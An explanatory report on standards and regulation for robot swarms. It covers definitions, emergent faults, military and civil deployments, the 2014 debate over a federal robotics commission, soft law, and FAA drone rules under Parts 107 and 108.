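# Standards and regulation for robot swarms: communication, rules of engagement, purpose limits, self-replication and override

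## What is a robot swarm, and how does a standard differ from a regulation?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages to pursue a common task, with no controller directing each robot. The idea comes from biology, where ants and starlings produce orderly group behaviour although no animal has a plan for the whole group. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) lists possible uses that include search and rescue, farming, environmental monitoring, logistics and cancer treatment by nanorobot swarms.

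Some people want binding law to govern robot swarms. Others would leave the matter to technical standards, which engineers mostly write, and a third group wants law to set the goals and leave the detail to standards. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a swarm and on what "standard" and "regulation" mean.

### Swarms and other fleets

A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. If a hundred pilots each control one drone, the drones are a remotely piloted fleet, however close together they fly. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, gives the example of a Turkish attack on a Syrian military convoy, which media reports called a swarm although people controlled the drones remotely. In a drone light show, nobody steers the drones in flight, but the drones do not usually coordinate with each other. Each follows a path that a designer set beforehand, as at the 2018 Winter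 Olympics in Pyeongchang, where according to Verbruggen the drones did not interact at all.

Warehouse fleets come closer to being swarms. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 sites. *DeepFleet* (2025), an Amazon Robotics paper on models that predict the robots' traffic, describes a centralized coordinator that issues their tasks. To a visitor, though, the robots may well look like a swarm as they move past each other with shelves and parcels on a busy floor.

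The border between a swarm and a centrally controlled group of robots is not sharp. *Towards applied swarm robotics* (2025), from the IRIDIA laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, argues that the field has held too rigidly to founding principles such as self-organisation and purely local sensing and communication, and that a swarm can use central components where they help while keeping its distributed character. FloatForm, a set of small self-assembling robot boats, combines control on board each boat with some light central planning (Nandi, 2026, *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms*). A definition that excludes only a controller directing each robot leaves room for such hybrids, because a central computer may still give the group a task or a map. This wider definition is also more practical for lawmakers, because manufacturers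 could avoid a rule that covered only fully decentralised groups by adding a small server.

The courier swarm, an invented example of a robot swarm, consists of 200 small delivery robots that work in one city district and move at up to 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Orders arrive from a depot. The robots decide among themselves which of them takes each parcel and which gives way when two meet on a narrow pavement. No computer holds the routes for all 200 robots.

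### How local rules produce group behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole swarm that arises from interactions between robots and is not written into any one of them. The standard illustration is flocking. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds fly as a flock if each one follows three rules: keep away from neighbours that are too close (separation), match the neighbours' average speed and direction (alignment), and move towards the neighbours' average position (cohesion). One simple way to write this for a robot, which repeats the calculation many times a second, is:

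new velocity = old velocity + *s*S + *a*A + *c*C

Here S points away from any neighbour that is too close, A is the neighbours' average velocity minus the robot's own, and C is the neighbours' average position minus the robot's own. The weights *s*, *a* and *c* set how strongly each rule counts. If *a* is 0.1, alignment removes a tenth of the difference between the robot's velocity and its neighbours' average at every step, and after a few dozen steps, robots that started out in all directions are moving in roughly the same one. The formula has no term for a flock, a leader or a shape, and the flock exists only because many robots apply the formula to each other at the same time.

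Winfield and colleagues observe that an unplanned property of this kind is a bug in most engineering, but the designer of a swarm wants it. They add that swarms are typically stochastic, meaning that chance affects what they do, so two runs of the same swarm can turn out differently.

Faults can emerge in the same way. Suppose every courier robot follows the rule "at a crossing, wait for the robot on your right". This works with two or three robots. But when four arrive at once, one from each side, each has a robot on its right, so all four wait indefinitely. An engineer who inspected any one of them would find its sensors working and its program running as written, because the fault arises only when four robots apply the rule together.

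Amazon's warehouses show that such trouble occurs in real fleets, and that central task assignment does not prevent it. The interactions of hundreds of robots produce congestion, deadlocks and waves of stop-and-go traffic, according to *DeepFleet*. The paper measures the loss as a fraction:

(actual travel time − travel time if the robots could not get in each other's way) ÷ actual travel time

A trip that takes 100 seconds, but would have taken 80 without interference from other robots, scores 0.2. The Amazon researchers tested how well different models could predict this score a minute ahead. The best model used only data on each robot's surroundings, including its 30 nearest neighbours, and had an error of 3.4 percent. A model about nine times as large, which used an image of the whole floor, had an error of 187 percent. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough,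 but it fits the idea that jams across a whole floor build up from interactions between neighbouring robots. A swarm is more exposed to such jams than a warehouse because it has no coordinator to notice them and reroute robots.

Robots in a swarm can congest their network as well as the space they move in. Ukrainian soldiers had this problem with an early version of their swarm software. The drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network, an officer recalled in *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025 republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. If each of *n* robots sends its status to every other robot, one round of updates takes *n*(*n* − 1) deliveries, which is 380 for 20 robots and 39,800 for the 200 in the courier swarm. A design that worked in a trial with 20 robots could therefore fail at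 full size without any change to the robots themselves.

This is why checking the safety of single robots cannot be enough. Winfield and colleagues adopt ten safety questions for swarms from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert. Only three concern the individual robot, while the other seven concern the swarm as a whole, such as whether its emergent behaviour can injure someone.

### How far deployment has come

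Swarms have mostly stayed in the laboratory. In a paper published in January 2025, Winfield and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real-world commercial deployment, although research projects had demonstrated many applications. In June of that year, *Towards applied swarm robotics* still found none reported in commerce or industry. It attributes much of this to hardware, because the robots that laboratories can afford in quantity have noisy sensors and unreliable motors. Even in experiments on foraging, which simulate fetching and carrying, the robots typically do not carry real objects. Regulators are also wary because swarm behaviour is hard to predict, and drone swarms usually need special exemptions to fly.

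Military use of swarms has advanced faster. In February 2021 Verbruggen wrote that no swarm had been used in battle. By September 2025, according to To Vima, Ukrainian units had been flying swarms for much of the previous year with software from Swarmer, a local company. A common mission uses a reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs. An operator sets a target zone and gives the command to engage once the drones spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones then determine among themselves when to release the bombs and which of them will do it. Such a mission takes three people instead of the nine needed before. One officer usually flew three drones, other units had flown up to eight, and Swarmer had tested 25.

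Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the newspaper that this falls short of what many would call a full swarm, which might mean hundreds of drones. His objection is about size, but the Ukrainian groups still meet the definition of a swarm, though a small one, because of how they coordinate. A person chooses the target area and orders the attack, but nobody directs each drone's part in it.

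It is harder to say how common drone swarms have become. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink is Swarmer's US chief executive, and the figure does not show how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with each other. In *Drone Swarms* (2026), a blog post on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, Artem Veselov credits Swarmer's system with elements of real swarm behaviour but finds that neither Ukraine nor Russia has swarms at scale.

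Many drone operations that are called swarms do not qualify. Veselov argues that Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are large salvos, because the drones generally keep to assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they share out targets among themselves. The 117 drones of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, were not a swarm either, because their coordination was planned in advance. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a newer system with which one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries in a month. This system also does not qualify, because it combines central planning with remote piloting. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator flies each drone by hand in the last minutes.

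Other cases are less clear. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration by the drone software company Auterion on a Maryland farm. Five drones flew 200 metres on their own and struck a tank with chalk bombs, but the operator had chosen a separate aiming point for each drone beforehand, so the attack itself needed little coordination between them. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the US Department of War is developing software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. Whether such a fleet is a swarm depends on how much the vehicles coordinate with each other, not on how many of them one operator directs.

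The same doubt applies to the most striking civil case. San Bernardino County in California has acquired five autonomous firefighting drones that one pilot can supervise, according to Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* (November 2026). They are a small swarm only if they divide a fire between them, rather than each flying its own assignment under the pilot's supervision. FloatForm's boats are closer to a swarm, but they have so far worked only in controlled experiments.

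The clearest swarms in regular use are military and have fewer than ten machines each. A civil swarm of 200 robots on city streets does not yet exist, but it may not be far off. Winfield and colleagues cite a forecast of swarms in cities within ten years. Anyone writing rules for civil swarms now is doing so mostly before the products exist and with little experience of accidents.

### Standards, regulation and the terms between them

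Regulation consists of binding rules made under law and enforced by a public authority. For example, European Union law requires that the parts of a toy for children under three be too large for a child to swallow or inhale, and a public authority can order an unsafe toy off the market. The law does not give a size in millimetres.

The size comes from a standard, an agreed technical specification that is voluntary unless a law, contract or buyer requires it. The European toy standard, EN 71, describes a test cylinder 31.7 millimetres across, about as wide as a young child's throat. A toy fails if a part fits entirely inside the cylinder in any position.

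A means of compliance links standards and regulations. It is a method, often a published standard, that a regulator accepts as showing that a legal requirement is met. The phrase is common in aviation, and EU product law uses the term "presumption of conformity" to similar effect. For example, if a toy maker follows the officially recognised parts of EN 71, the authorities presume that the toy meets the legal requirements those parts cover. The maker may choose another method, but must then prove that it is good enough.

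Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or review that shows whether a product meets a standard or a legal requirement. Manufacturers can sometimes do it themselves. An EU toy maker, for example, may assess its own toy if it has applied recognised standards to every relevant hazard. Otherwise, an independent body must examine a sample.

A standard's legal status can also change while its text stays the same. The main American toy standard, ASTM F963, was voluntary until Congress made it mandatory in 2008. Winfield and colleagues list standards, a law and a regulator as the three things regulation needs. The European toy rules suggest a somewhat looser link between standards and regulation, since a maker can satisfy the law without following the standard, though it takes more work.

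This arrangement works less well for swarms. By testing one toy, a laboratory learns something about every identical toy from the same factory, but by testing one courier robot, it learns much less about how 200 of them will behave together on a street. The four robots stuck at the crossing would each have passed when tested individually.

### Five things a swarm standard might cover

Five technical matters recur in debates about machines of this kind. They come from separate fields, and each needs its own justification.

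- **Communication:** a standard could fix which messages the robots exchange, in what form and how quickly, so that courier robots from different makers can understand each other.
- **Rules of engagement:** in military use these are instructions saying when, where and how a force may be used, and by extension they can state how civilian robots may act around people, for example when a courier robot must stop for a pedestrian.
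- **Purpose limits:** these restrict the tasks, places, times, payloads or numbers for which a swarm may be used, so that a swarm approved to carry parcels in one district does not end up filming residents in another.
- **Self-replication caps:** these limit how many copies of themselves machines may make, or their access to what they need in order to make them.
- **Override:** this is a means by which people can stop, recall or take control of a swarm whatever its own program says, even when the robots are spread over a whole district.

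## Why do some people prefer standards and others regulation?

Rules on these five matters could come from a standards committee or a legislature. People who favour standards tend to stress that committees have technical knowledge and can change rules more easily, while people who favour regulation point out that some companies will ignore a rule unless an authority can punish them.

### The case for standards

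Engineers who build robots understand them better than legislators do. How often a courier robot should send its position to its neighbours depends on its speed, its radio and the number of robots nearby, and a committee of engineers can try several values before recommending one. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) argues more generally that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge needed to write detailed rules for new technology. His argument supports leaving the details to engineers, although he would rather have judges apply old, general law to new cases.

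A committee can also revise a standard without waiting for a legislature to act. Marchant, Allenby and colleagues (2011), in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, give a related example from nanotechnology, where the Foresight Institute had updated its voluntary guidelines six times. But committees do not always use this freedom. *Policy brief for standard and policymakers* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) discusses ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots. The standard's working group planned to revise the definition of these robots to take account of users such as children, elderly people and pregnant women, but the 2020 revision did not make this change.

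Standards are easier to apply across borders than laws, because manufacturers in any country can follow the same specification. Standards for robot swarms could follow the model of medicine, where regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan meet to agree on common technical requirements for new drugs, partly so that companies do not have to repeat the same tests for each market.

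The most practical argument for standards is that they let robots from different makers work together. If six companies run courier robots in one district and each uses its own message format, they need 15 translations, one for each pair of companies. With a common format, each company adapts its robots only once. Companies benefit from adopting such a standard even when no one forces them to, because their robots can then agree with other companies' robots on which goes first at a crossing.

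### The case for regulation

That incentive disappears when a rule costs a company money and mainly benefits other people. Suppose a voluntary standard asks courier robots to slow from 1.5 metres per second to 1 on busy pavements. A 300-metre trip then takes 300 seconds instead of 200. Pedestrians get most of the benefit, while a company that ignores the standard delivers faster than rivals that follow it. Regulation removes this advantage because it binds every company, and a public authority can fine a company that breaks the rule or order its robots off the street.

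Regulation can also give a say to people who neither make nor buy the robots. Residents can vote for the legislators who pass a law, and they can often comment on a draft regulation. They have less contact with standards committees. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch write that ISO and similar bodies welcome participants but do not actively ask user groups to join, and they warn that this creates power imbalances over time.

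Only law can forbid a product or a use outright. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the GUARD Act. Its sponsors want to put certain humanoid and four-legged robots on a federal list of communications equipment that threatens national security, and so end imports from China and other rival states, according to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026). A standards committee could write a security test for such robots, but it could not block imports of robots that failed it.

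A ban can also be narrow. A 1995 protocol to a UN weapons convention forbids the use and trade of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but states may still develop and stockpile them. Marchant and colleagues list this among many precedents for limits on particular weapons. They also warn that restrictions based on quantities or intended use can be exceptionally difficult to verify without intrusive inspections. This is a problem for swarms, because the same robots might be switched from carrying parcels to carrying cameras or weapons.

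### The 2014 dispute over a robotics commission

In September 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a US federal robotics agency in Brookings' *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*. He began with a case in which the government lacked expertise. After Toyota drivers reported that their cars accelerated unexpectedly, Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for electronic causes. The department's road safety agency could not untangle the car's software from its hardware, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo doubted that the government could keep borrowing NASA's engineers once robots were common.

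Calo also complained that each agency dealt with its own kind of robot and learned little from the others, and that agencies were sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. The aviation regulator refused Amazon's plan to deliver goods by drone because it did not know how to assess it. Some critics thought the medical regulator had approved surgical robots too quickly because it treated them like ordinary keyhole surgery.

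Calo's discussion of emergent behaviour is the part of the paper most relevant to swarms. Liability in criminal and accident law often depends on what a person intended or could have foreseen, and behaviour that nobody programmed is hard to foresee. Calo therefore expected a growing number of "victims without perpetrators". Companies may use dangerous robots too much if they do not pay for the harm their robots do, but fear of unlimited liability may stop them from ever using helpful ones.

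The proposed commission would have been a small group of engineers and experts in law and policy. It would have funded research, advised other agencies and lawmakers, and filed expert briefs in court cases. It would not have made rules, "at least not in any initial incarnation", and Calo thought it highly undesirable to put robotics under a general enforcement regime so early.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar at the Mercatus Center, replied later that month in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). He defended "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try out new technology unless a thorough analysis of costs and benefits shows a clear need to restrict it in advance. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, requires developers to show first that an invention will do no harm. Thierer preferred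 education, social pressure, self-regulation and general law such as product liability.

Thierer did not believe that the commission would remain advisory, since few agencies with expertise in a technology have not regulated it. Thierer also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. In the decades after the Second World War, airlines used the Civil Aeronautics Board to limit competition, until reformers under President Carter concluded that abolishing it was the only realistic solution. Reason's *Regulatory Robophobia* took up both objections and asked why robot makers would not try to influence the commission as other industries had done.

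Calo warned that other countries might overtake the United States in robotics if it lacked a legal and policy infrastructure for the technology. Thierer answered that the country had led in steam power without a "Federal Steam Agency", and in computing and the internet without new agencies for them. The steam example only partly supports his argument, because the industry grew without an agency to direct it but did become subject to binding safety rules. Congress tightened federal inspection of steamboats in 1852, after boiler explosions had killed large numbers of passengers.

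Thierer's preferred remedy, product liability, is also harder to apply to a swarm than to a single machine. The journalist Wayne Rash, who reported on the Brookings event, remembered a robot that carried mail around a large military building and stopped when a person came too close. In *Future of Robotics Debate Stumbles Over Question*, Rash (2014) asked whether the government, the manufacturer or the programmer would have been liable if it had failed to stop and run over someone's foot. With one robot, a court can at least look for the defect, and under strict liability the manufacturer of a defective product pays even if it was not careless. In a swarm, each robot may work as designed while their interaction causes harm, as when four courier robots block a crossing. If the four come from different manufacturers, it may be hard to prove that any one product was defective.

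### The objection that nobody had defined a robot

Rash complained mainly that the Brookings analysts had not agreed on what robotics was. Frank Tobe, publisher of The Robot Report, also argued in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that "you cannot regulate something that you have not defined". Tobe added that Calo had overlooked existing US robotics bodies and programmes, such as the National Robotics Initiative.

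Calo defined robots as physical systems that sense, process and act upon the world, which is broad enough to include a heating system with a thermostat. The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow doubted that the law could separate robots from computers, and Thierer agreed. Calo replied that physical harm makes a legal difference. If a word processor crashes and destroys a document, the user usually cannot sue the software company, but the rule that protects the company does not apply when a fault injures someone.

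Calo's own example shows the harm a poor definition can do. In 2011 Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars and defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted artificial intelligence for a human operator in any way. Some cars already on sale could brake by themselves to avoid a crash, so the law would have placed heavy obligations on ordinary vehicles. The state had to repeal the definition and write a new one.

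The law professor Woodrow Hartzog partly answered the objection in Stanford CIS's *The Sheer Difficulty of Defining What a Robot Is*. He said many existing laws can deal with robots without defining them, but new rules that apply only to robots may need a definition. The same reasoning suggests that Calo's commission could have started with a loose definition, because bad advice about a borderline machine does limited harm. But a manufacturer that faces a fine needs to know whether its product counts as a robot. A binding law on swarms would therefore need a more precise definition, and it would also have to say when a group of robots becomes a swarm.

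### What each side has argued since

Calo repeated the proposal in Scientific American that November, according to Gallagher Law Library's *A Federal Robotics Commission?* (2014). Others made similar proposals. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch mention a 2015 plan by Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach for committees to coordinate the governance of new technologies, and the European Parliament's 2017 call for a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence.

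Thierer has kept the same position as the debate has moved from robots to artificial intelligence. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog to which Thierer contributes, objects that precautionary policy treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". In a 2023 post on the same blog, Thierer opposed two US senators' plan for a digital regulator with licensing powers.

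Dickinson's 2026 article makes a fuller case against early law. It describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, discourage experiments and go out of date, and that new law should be "rare, modest, and general" because general law against fraud and injury already covers most of the harm. For the opposing view, Dickinson cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who in 2024 called the supposed conflict between digital regulation and innovation a "false choice".

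In 2026 members of Congress revived the idea of a robotics commission, with a different purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's bill of the same name, introduced in February and June, would set up a commission of up to 18 experts to study robotics and advise Congress. Like Calo's commission, it would have no power to make rules, but unlike Calo's it would be temporary. It would deliver its final report within two years and close 18 months later, leaving little time for the growth in power that Thierer feared. The topics listed in the bills include competitiveness, investment, workers and supply chains, but not safety or liability, though the commission could add other topics.

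Both bills also define robotics in five overlapping ways. One definition, which is close to Calo's wording, covers machines that sense their environment, process the information and act directly on their surroundings. Each courier robot would fit this definition, but the bills' definitions describe individual machines and have no term for a group that acts together. Two sponsors of the House bill, Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan, also support the GUARD Act, so the same politicians can support both an advisory body for robotics in general and a ban on particular robots.

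### Why the choice is partly a false one

Winfield and colleagues consider a law, a regulator and standards necessary for regulation, and each has a different role. For the courier swarm, a law might require operators to keep pedestrians safe. A regulator would inspect the robots and could suspend the service. A standard would describe a test, such as one where a dummy is moved into the path of ten robots travelling at full speed and all ten must stop before touching it.

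A law, a regulator and a standard each do little without the other two. Without a law, the operator of a swarm can ignore a failed test. Without a regulator, the operator may never have to run the test, and without a standard, the operator and the inspector can argue indefinitely about what "safe" means. People who want effective regulation therefore need good standards too.

The standard also has to be more precise than the law. ISO 13482 requires that wrong decisions by a personal care robot not cause an "unacceptable risk of harm", but Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch found that it does not define which risks are acceptable or give criteria for deciding. An inspector who relied on that clause would have no more guidance than the law alone provides.

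The three-part scheme leaves some room for choice, because a regulator can write its own tests and courts can do part of a regulator's work by awarding damages after an accident. Thierer's position amounts to keeping general law and the courts without a special regulator for robots. People who accept that law and standards belong together can therefore still disagree about whether a standard should be compulsory, who should write it, and whether officials should check robots in advance or judges should assess them after an accident.

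The scheme also helps to explain why codes of ethics have had limited effect. Winfield and colleagues mention one survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for robotics and artificial intelligence, and another of 146 guidelines published between 2015 and 2021. They quote the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff's complaint that "deviations from the various codes of ethics have no consequences". In a Technology Liberation Front post introducing a later report, Thierer also thought there were probably too many such frameworks, but he took their number as evidence that people were already watching the technology closely.

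Hagendorff's criticism applies to any voluntary standard that nobody demands. It applies less to a standard with a clear test, because a buyer can write the test into a contract and refuse robots that fail. This is harder with a principle such as fairness. The British standard BS 8611 is in between. It gives designers guidance on 20 ethical hazards of robots and suggests how to verify that they have reduced each risk, but leaves them to judge what could go wrong.

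### Soft law for military robots

Soft law sets out principles or norms without creating enforceable legal duties. It is more formal than a company's own code but weaker than a treaty. In 2011, Marchant and colleagues reviewed several soft-law arrangements for robots that could kill without human control. They expected governments to start with soft law because treaties take a long time to negotiate and might not be practicable in the short term. UN talks on autonomous weapons have still not produced a binding treaty.

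A code of conduct is the simplest form of standard. In 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned them into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, and many scientists around the world followed them. This partly answers Hagendorff, since a code can have consequences if a funder insists on it. But anyone can write a code, and in synthetic biology the US government and two industry groups proposed competing ones, with nothing to determine which took precedence.

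Officials from different countries can also meet regularly to coordinate their national rules. Marchant and colleagues give the example of the Australia Group, in which 41 countries agreed on a list of materials that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The agreement is not legally binding and depends on the good faith of governments, but each member controls the listed exports under its own law, so exporters can still face binding rules.

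Confidence-building measures suit countries that distrust each other. These are limited steps that reduce suspicion before any larger agreement. For military robots, a group of countries could pause deployment for a limited time or exchange technical information on how to verify a future treaty. One country can also take such a step alone. But a country can stop cooperating when it sees an advantage in doing so.

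A framework convention comes closest to a treaty with firm duties. Countries first sign an agreement with little substance, which commits them to regular meetings and a procedure for adding stricter rules. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer began as a rather weak agreement, which countries strengthened through the Montreal Protocol and later amendments. This approach draws in countries that would refuse firm duties at the start, but the stricter rules may never follow.

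### Who can ignore a voluntary standard?

Some companies will ignore a voluntary standard. Supporters of standards reply that buyers often insist on one. A city could require robots to meet a safety standard before using its pavements, and an insurer could refuse to cover robots that fail it. This is a good reply, but it relies on outsiders to compel companies to follow the standard. It also depends on buyers who care about the people at risk. Customers of a courier service mostly want their parcels quickly, and pedestrians, who bear much of the danger, have no part in the sale.

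Regulation does not reach everyone either, since a criminal can build a swarm without asking permission. Marchant and colleagues note that arms control treaties generally apply only to states, which can refuse to join or later withdraw, and that terrorist groups might also use lethal robots. Still, the law lets authorities act against an offender they catch, a power that standards bodies lack.

### Who pays for the rules, and who shapes them?

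Writing a standard takes many hours of expert work, and employers usually pay for the engineers they send to the committee. A large manufacturer can afford this more easily than a start-up or a residents' association, so it may have more influence over the text. Developers also have to buy many of the standards, and Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch found that learning the relevant rules and proving a robot's safety can burden small companies in particular. Standards for different fields can conflict.

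The more robots a company sells, the less it pays per robot to show that its design meets a standard. If this costs 500,000 euros, a company that sells 10,000 robots pays 50 euros per robot, while one that builds only the 200 robots of the courier swarm pays 2,500. An established company may therefore welcome a demanding standard that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

Legislation can have the same effect. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small competitor, said it lacked the means to comply. Companies sometimes ask for regulation. Google lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, which Calo took as evidence that clear rules can help innovators. The lobbying is equally consistent with Thierer's fear that large companies will shape the rules they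 have to follow.

Industry influence is therefore a reason to watch how both standards and regulations are made, but not a clear reason to prefer either. Public money could pay for user groups to join standards committees, and legislators could require an agency to publish the evidence behind its rules. Winfield and colleagues suggest that, before engineers design a swarm, its developers present the idea to a group that could reject it altogether. The group might include community representatives, local officials, lawyers, regulators and environmental groups. Because the suggestion is not binding, a developer who expected a rejection could skip the meeting unless a law or a funder required it.

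### Does early law fix the wrong design?

The lawyer John Frank Weaver argued in 2014 that legislators should regulate artificial intelligence "early and often". Robohub's *Hot topic* (2014) quotes his argument that the labour and safety laws that followed the Industrial Revolution took 100 years, and "We don't get that much time anymore". Thierer found this contradictory, because if robots develop faster than legislators can write laws, as Weaver said, legislators can get ahead of them only by stopping the technology.

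Nevada's faulty definition supports Thierer's worry about early law, but the state had replaced it by 2013. A mistake is easier to correct when it harms large companies that can complain. It may last longer if established companies benefit from it or if the procedure for changing it is slow. Dickinson describes how changing a formal rule takes US agencies so many steps that they increasingly issue informal guidance instead, which is less open to public scrutiny.

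Waiting can also make regulation harder. Marchant and colleagues cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Before people use a technology widely, nobody knows enough about its risks to regulate it well, but once it is in wide use, commercial interests make it hard to change. Civil swarms are still at the early stage, but if several cities buy thousands of courier robots that cannot exchange messages with other makers' robots, a later rule requiring a common message format could force the operators to replace them.

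Legislators can reduce the danger of legislating early by stating the result they want and leaving the design open. A law requiring a human pilot for every delivery robot would rule out a courier swarm, however safe, whereas one requiring operators to prevent collisions with pedestrians would allow a swarm, a centrally controlled fleet or some later design. Engineers could then write a test for each design and revise it as they learned from accidents. The test could still be wrong, and a popular standard can lock in a poor design as a law can, because companies that have built thousands of robots to meet it will resist a change.

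## Which laws and standards already apply to swarms?

Legislators and standards committees had single machines in mind when they wrote almost all the rules that now apply to swarms. A company that operates 200 robots must make sure each one complies, and it may also need special permission to operate that many. The rules also depend heavily on whether the robots fly. Aviation authorities decide in advance who may fly a drone and where, whereas a robot on the pavement may be subject only to product safety law and local rules.

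### The American rule against flying several drones

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) through a set of rules called Part 107. Section 107.35 forbids anyone to pilot, or act as the observer for, more than one drone at a time. According to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, a swarm can still fly with a waiver, which permits an operator to depart from a particular rule on conditions the FAA sets.

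To get a Part 107 waiver, the operator describes the planned flights and explains how it will control each risk. The FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver*, a guide for applicants, lists light shows, farm surveys and large-scale mapping as reasons for flying several drones at once. It recommends applying at least 90 days ahead.

Waivers can cover very large groups. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allowed Sky Elements to fly up to 18,825 drones in light shows near Blue Ridge, Texas, between 26 September and 31 October. The waiver's 38 conditions show what a regulator requires when thousands of robots move at once, although light shows are not swarms.

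Several conditions concern the group. The pilot must stop the show and land the drones if five or more behave abnormally, and must land them immediately if three hit the outer boundary of the flying area. There must be one observer for every 500 drones, or 38 for the full number. A fault in one drone must not interfere with any other. The company must test any increase in the number of drones, or any new software, in a closed area before performing with it in public. This last condition addresses designs that work with 20 robots but fail with 200.

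Other conditions protect the audience. A drone that crosses the outer boundary must cut its motors, so the company has to keep spectators out of the area where it could fall. Without air resistance, a drone that lost power at the maximum height of 1,250 feet (381 metres) while moving sideways at 10 metres per second would fall for about 8.8 seconds and land about 88 metres away. The company's calculation must also allow for a tailwind and add a safety margin.

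These conditions would be harder to apply to a swarm. In a light show, a drone is behaving abnormally if it leaves its planned path. A swarm works out its paths in flight, so an observer has no list of correct positions and might not notice that a fifth drone had gone wrong. The waiver also covers only one circle of land and the makes of drone and control software named in the application. Using a different drone would require a new application or an amendment.

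Part 107 also limits delivery companies, because it requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. The FAA can waive this rule, but not for flights that carry other people's property for payment, according to the list of waivable rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A company that wants to deliver parcels out of sight therefore usually needs certification as an air carrier under Part 135. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts only seven drone operators with that certification.

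### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Part 107 makes one remote pilot directly responsible for each flight. Part 108 would move this responsibility to the company (Nilsson 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*), which is the most important change for swarms. An operations supervisor would answer for safety overall, and flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

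Holding the company responsible fits a swarm better than the present rule does. Nobody steers each drone in a swarm, so a "pilot" would answer for decisions the drones made among themselves. The company chooses the software, the number of drones and the staff who watch them, and it can change all three after an accident.

The proposal is vaguer about how many drones one person may watch. A flight coordinator could have no more than he or she can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case. Emergencies matter most here because many drones can fail at once. If a coordinator needs 30 seconds to deal with each faulty drone, a radio failure that affects 20 drones would take ten minutes to handle.

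Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) lists the permit limits for each kind of work. A delivery company could fly up to 100 drones at a time, each weighing at most 55 pounds, but not over areas in the two highest of five population-density categories. The limit would be 25 drones for aerial surveys and 10 for farm work, where each drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. Beyond these limits, a company would need a certificate, which would require a training programme, a formal safety management system and closer inspection.

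If the 200 couriers flew, their operator would therefore need a certificate. The limit is a rough guide to risk because it depends on the number of drones, not on how they coordinate. A company would need a certificate to fly 101 drones that never exchange messages, but might need only a permit for 100 that constantly renegotiate their routes. The FAA could catch this difference in its case-by-case review, but only if it knew to check how the drones coordinate.

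Part 108 would also rely heavily on standards. Manufacturers would test their drones against FAA-accepted industry standards and declare that the drones complied, instead of obtaining the traditional airworthiness certificate. Data companies approved by the FAA could keep different operators' drones apart, partly by comparing flight plans before take-off. Comparing plans in advance is awkward for a swarm, which may not settle its routes until it is in the air.

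DLA Piper (2025) reported in October that industry groups objected that the proposal leaves almost no room for a pilot to take manual control. This matters less for a swarm, since nobody can fly 200 drones by hand. A more relevant complaint, from Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, is that the FAA promotes "scalable" operations without defining the term, which could mean fifty drones at once or simply a larger area.

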